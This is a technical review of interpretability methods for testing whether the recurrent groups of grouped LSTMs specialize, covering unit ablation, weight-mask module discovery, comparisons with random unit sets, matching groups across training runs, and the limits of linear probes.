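The comparison without the penalty provides little evidence about grouped LSTMs, because that network was dense and divided into halves in name only, so nothing would have led a function to concentrate in one half. A better test would train a block-diagonal network with and without the penalty, to see how much specialization the block-diagonal structure produces by itself.

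Other training methods make modules compete. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), an image-classification study, modules competed for input and specialized without being assigned roles. The study also reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters lowered accuracy and did not give the modules meaningful roles.

One could add a mutual-information penalty to a grouped LSTM, but the groups' shared input would complicate this. A strong penalty could push the groups toward different features of the word, or make one group discard information the network needs.

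## Whether the groups of a trained LSTM specialize: measurements and controls

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of what the individual groups of a trained LSTM do. The papers that introduced grouped LSTMs report perplexity, translation scores and speed. No study seems to have probed sLSTM heads or DreamerV3's blocks individually, removed them one at a time or compared their activity. Kraus and colleagues' statement that sLSTM heads can specialize remains untested.

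*RT-Tango* (2026) describes a speech enhancement network for hearing aids. Its recurrent groups handle separate frequency bands, and rearrangement lets the groups exchange information. The paper justifies grouping mainly by the reduction in computation. If the groups turned out to handle different sounds, the most likely reason would be that the designers gave them different frequencies.

*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) compared groups of units within one layer of an LSTM language model. It sorted the units into sets of 100 by how long they retain information, not by how they are connected, then changed a word in the text and measured how quickly the effect of the change on each set faded. The same test would work on the groups of a block-diagonal LSTM, whose units are not sorted by retention time beforehand.

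The best available evidence comes from ordinary dense LSTMs. If an ability is already concentrated in a few units of a dense network, finding it in one group of a grouped network doesn't show that the grouping caused the concentration.

### Number units in a dense LSTM

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a model trained on Wikipedia, with two dense layers of 650 units each. They gave it the start of a sentence, such as "the boys near the car", and checked whether it gave "greet" a higher probability than "greets", which guessing would get right half the time. They then repeated the test for each of the 1,300 units, with only that unit set to zero.

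Two units stood out, both in the second layer:

| Sentences | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | Little change | 54.0% |

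"Little change" means a loss of less than 10%. Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones, but only when other words separate the subject from the verb. On a set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%.

Both units store the subject's number by keeping their forget gates open and their input gates nearly closed until the verb. Unit 1150, in the same layer, helps control those gates. It is active from the subject to the verb, and its weights to the two forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight. Its weights to the two input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below the average.

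In a block-diagonal layer, these weights could exist only if all three units were in the same group. If we divided the 650 units at random into five groups of 130, the three would share a group only about 4% of the time. A grouped network would therefore have to learn the whole circuit inside one group, get the signal about sentence structure from the layer below, or work without that signal.

In the dense network, too, one could easily mistake an arbitrary set of units for a specialized group. However we divide its second layer into five sets of 130 units, exactly one set contains unit 776. Removing that set would very likely ruin agreement with distant plural subjects, so it would look like a "plural group" even though its other 129 units might have nothing to do with plurals.

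### Finding modules with weight masks

Removing single units can miss an ability that depends on many weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for such sets of weights directly. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights and then learned which weights it needed for one part of the task. Each weight $w_i$ gets a score $\ell_i$ and stays in the network with probability $\sigma(\ell_i)$. Training adjusts only the scores, to minimize

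$$L_{\text{part}} + \alpha\sum_i \ell_i,$$

where $L_{\text{part}}$ is the error on the chosen part and $\alpha$ sets the pressure to discard weights. At the end, every weight with a probability above one half stays, and the rest become zero.

They applied this to LSTMs on two arithmetic tasks. In one, the network adds or multiplies two numbers, depending on an instruction, and uses the same inputs and outputs for both operations. In the other, it adds two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. All answers are modulo 100, so guessing is right about 1% of the time.

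| Weights left in the LSTM | Addition | Multiplication | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only those for addition, or the first sum | 100% | 3% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 2% | 6% | 2% | 100% |
| Only those for multiplication, or the second sum | 2% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except those | 1% | 2% | 99% | 2% |

The LSTM used almost entirely separate weights for the two sums, although both required the same operation. Removing the weights for either addition or multiplication ruined both, even though they are different operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

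This result should make us cautious about grouped LSTMs, because four groups that each read their own slice of the input could likewise have learned four versions of one operation. *GhostRNN* (2024) also reports redundancy among the hidden units of a GRU trained for speech enhancement, and uses this redundancy to make the network smaller.

An LSTM may also divide a task differently from how a researcher would. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves. They then learned a mask on its weights from examples in which "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. The mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move, and the network did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words. It had apparently learned weights for particular combinations instead of one rule for all of them.

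The method could show which groups of a grouped LSTM contain the weights for an ability. If 90% of them were in one of four equal groups, that would be good evidence that the group handles the ability, whereas about 25% in each would suggest that all the groups share it. A researcher would still need to check whether the same group held most of the weights for other abilities.

### Importance and specialization in an invented example

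Suppose we remove each group of a four-group LSTM in turn and measure how accurately the network makes verbs agree with their subjects, closes quotation marks, and recalls a name from earlier in the text. The invented numbers below give the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for two such networks. The last row is the average loss from removing random sets of units, each the size of one group.

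| Removed | Network 1: agreement | Network 1: quotation marks | Network 1: names | Network 2: agreement | Network 2: quotation marks | Network 2: names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 31 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Group B | 1 | 28 | 2 | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| Group C | 3 | 1 | 24 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Group D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Random set | 9 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

In Network 1, groups A, B and C each matter mainly for one ability. For example, of the 36 points lost when group A is removed, 31 (86%) are in agreement. In Network 2, group B is very important, but the ability most affected by removing it accounts for only 37% of the points lost, close to the 33% we would expect if the group mattered equally for all three abilities. Group B might supply something that every prediction needs, or the other groups might have learned little.

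Group D in Network 1 could be idle, do a job that none of the three tests covers, or hold a spare copy of another group's information. Csordás and colleagues found signs of such copies in the two-sums task. When they removed the hidden-layer weights for one sum but restored all the input and output weights, the network still got about 90% of both sums right.

Comparing abilities also requires a common scale for drops in accuracy. Chance accuracy is 50% on a choice between two verb forms, while accuracy at recalling a name can fall almost to zero. Dividing each drop by the gap between normal accuracy and chance corrects for this. On sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", Lakretz and colleagues' model lost 33.0 of the 37.2 points in that gap, or 89%, when unit 988 was removed.

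### Comparing groups with random sets

Hod, Filan and colleagues developed this kind of comparison for image-recognition networks in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They divided the neurons into clusters, using either the weights between them or the correlations in their activity, and compared each cluster with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

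They measured importance by how much accuracy fell when they removed a cluster. To see whether a cluster served particular classes of image, they took the difference between the largest and smallest loss for any class. If $p_i$ is the rank of cluster $i$ among the random sets, scaled so that values near 0 mean a stronger effect, their summary score for $n$ clusters is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

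Clusters no different from random sets would score about 0.98. In VGG-16, a large image network, clusters based on weights across the whole network scored 2.54 for importance and 0.49 for differences between classes. More of these clusters were highly important than chance would predict, but the clusters were less specific to particular classes than random sets were. This result resembles Network 2 in the invented example.

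The clusters may still have had another kind of function, such as detecting textures or shapes that many classes share. Hod and colleagues also generated images that strongly activated a whole cluster, and by this measure the neurons in many clusters were more closely related than random neurons were. A group in an LSTM might likewise handle something more general than agreement or quotation marks.

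The average loss from random sets isn't enough to judge whether a group in a grouped LSTM specializes. In Network 1, the average of 9 points for agreement could mean that every random set causes a loss of about 9, or that a quarter of them cause a loss of 30 and the rest a loss of 2. We would expect the second pattern if agreement depended on a single unit, since a random quarter of the layer contains that unit a quarter of the time. Group A would then be no more specialized than any other set containing that unit.

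If agreement instead depended on 20 units, all in group A, a random quarter of the layer would contain about five of them. The chance of it containing all 20 is less than one in a trillion, so losing group A would do far more damage than losing almost any random set.

Removing a random set of units disrupts all four groups, because the set includes units from each, whereas removing one group leaves the other three intact. The total losses are therefore not quite comparable, and the pattern of losses across abilities is safer evidence of specialization.

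Even a consistent difference from random sets can be tiny. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) compares removing selected attention heads from Transformers with removing the same number of random heads. Removing the selected heads had a larger effect in 13 of 16 comparisons, but the median difference in the measured probability was only 0.000035.

A grouped network also needs to be compared with an ungrouped network with equally few weights, because sparsity alone may encourage specialization. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained feedforward networks without built-in groups on five calculations at once and silenced their weights one at a time. In the deepest hidden layer, a score for how strongly the important weights served particular calculations rose from 0.28 without a sparsity penalty to 0.88 with a strong one.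 A band matrix with as many weights as the block-diagonal one would be a suitable control for an LSTM.

### Repeating the training and matching the groups

Training one network isn't enough to tell whether grouping regularly produces a division of labor or whether it arose by chance from the starting weights. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, trained eight dense LSTMs on French text and looked for units that matter for gender agreement. They found one to five such units in each network, and removing a single unit could lower accuracy by more than 40% on some sentences.

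Their table lists 14 units across the eight networks, and no unit number appears twice. This is expected, since units start with random weights and their numbering is arbitrary. But the networks also differed in how they tracked gender. Some had one unit for the gender of singular nouns and another for that of plural nouns, while others used a single unit for both.

Removing these units disrupted feminine agreement much more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the networks treat masculine gender as the default and store it more diffusely. A test of groups should therefore include both genders, because a group that stores gender might appear unimportant if all the test sentences had masculine nouns.

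Groups have arbitrary numbers too, so group A in one run may correspond to group C in the next. To compare two runs, a researcher can describe each group by its row of losses, $a_i$ in the first run and $b_j$ in the second, and choose the matching $\pi$ that maximizes the total similarity:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\operatorname{sim}(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)}).$$

Four groups can be matched across two runs in 24 ways, and eight groups in 40,320. Choosing the best of so many matchings makes even unrelated runs look somewhat alike, so the researcher should apply the same procedure to random sets of units to measure how much similarity it produces by chance.

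Matching can also make two runs look more similar than they are. If agreement, quotation marks and names each depend on a different group in both runs, some matching will always line them up perfectly. Checking which abilities share a group is more informative. With four groups and random placement, two abilities would share a group a quarter of the time, and would share one in all five of five runs only about once in a thousand. If agreement and relative clauses always shared a group, that would suggest a real division of labor. They might share one because the units that track grammatical number depend on information about whether a clause is open.

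Some differences will remain after any matching. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) describes two Transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Only one had a head that focused on locations, which seemed important for writing summaries.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

Probing a group is easier than removing it, but a probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing, as Béna and Goodman found with their untrained modules. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then an untrained network. When the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly.

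They also suggest running the prediction in reverse, to see how much of the network's activity the two numbers explain. With 1,024 units, the numbers explained about 99% of the variation in a network trained with strong regularization but only about 20% in the untrained one, even though the probe worked equally well on both. A group in an LSTM processes much more than two numbers, but a group of 2,048 cells also gives a probe far more values to predict from. Probing an untrained copy of the same LSTM would show how much of the probe's success comes from training.

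Information that a network has learned to encode may still have no effect on the prediction in question. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to read the subject's number from all of their network's units except 776 and 988. The probe worked at first, but by the second noun it gave the wrong answer, because the remaining units tracked the number of the latest noun. Testing the probe only at the subject would have wrongly suggested that these units retain the subject's number.

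In a grouped LSTM, the output weights show part of what the network uses. Suppose a top-layer group's state is $h^k = z\,u + r$, where $z$ is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, $u$ is a fixed direction and $r$ is everything else. Its contribution to the score of "were" minus the score of "was" is

$$(v^k_{\text{were}} - v^k_{\text{was}})\cdot(z\,u + r),$$

where $v^k_{\text{were}}$ and $v^k_{\text{was}}$ are the group's output weights for the two words. If the difference between these weights is at right angles to $u$, then $z$ has no direct effect on the choice of verb. A probe could still read it perfectly. The group might also use $z$ to update its own memory, so its recurrent weights need checking as well.

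A more direct test is to run the network on two sentences that differ only in the subject's number and swap one group's hidden state and memory between the two runs. If the network's preferred verb changes from "was" to "were", the network uses the number stored in that group. If the verb doesn't change, the group may still store the number, but another group may outweigh its effect on the output.
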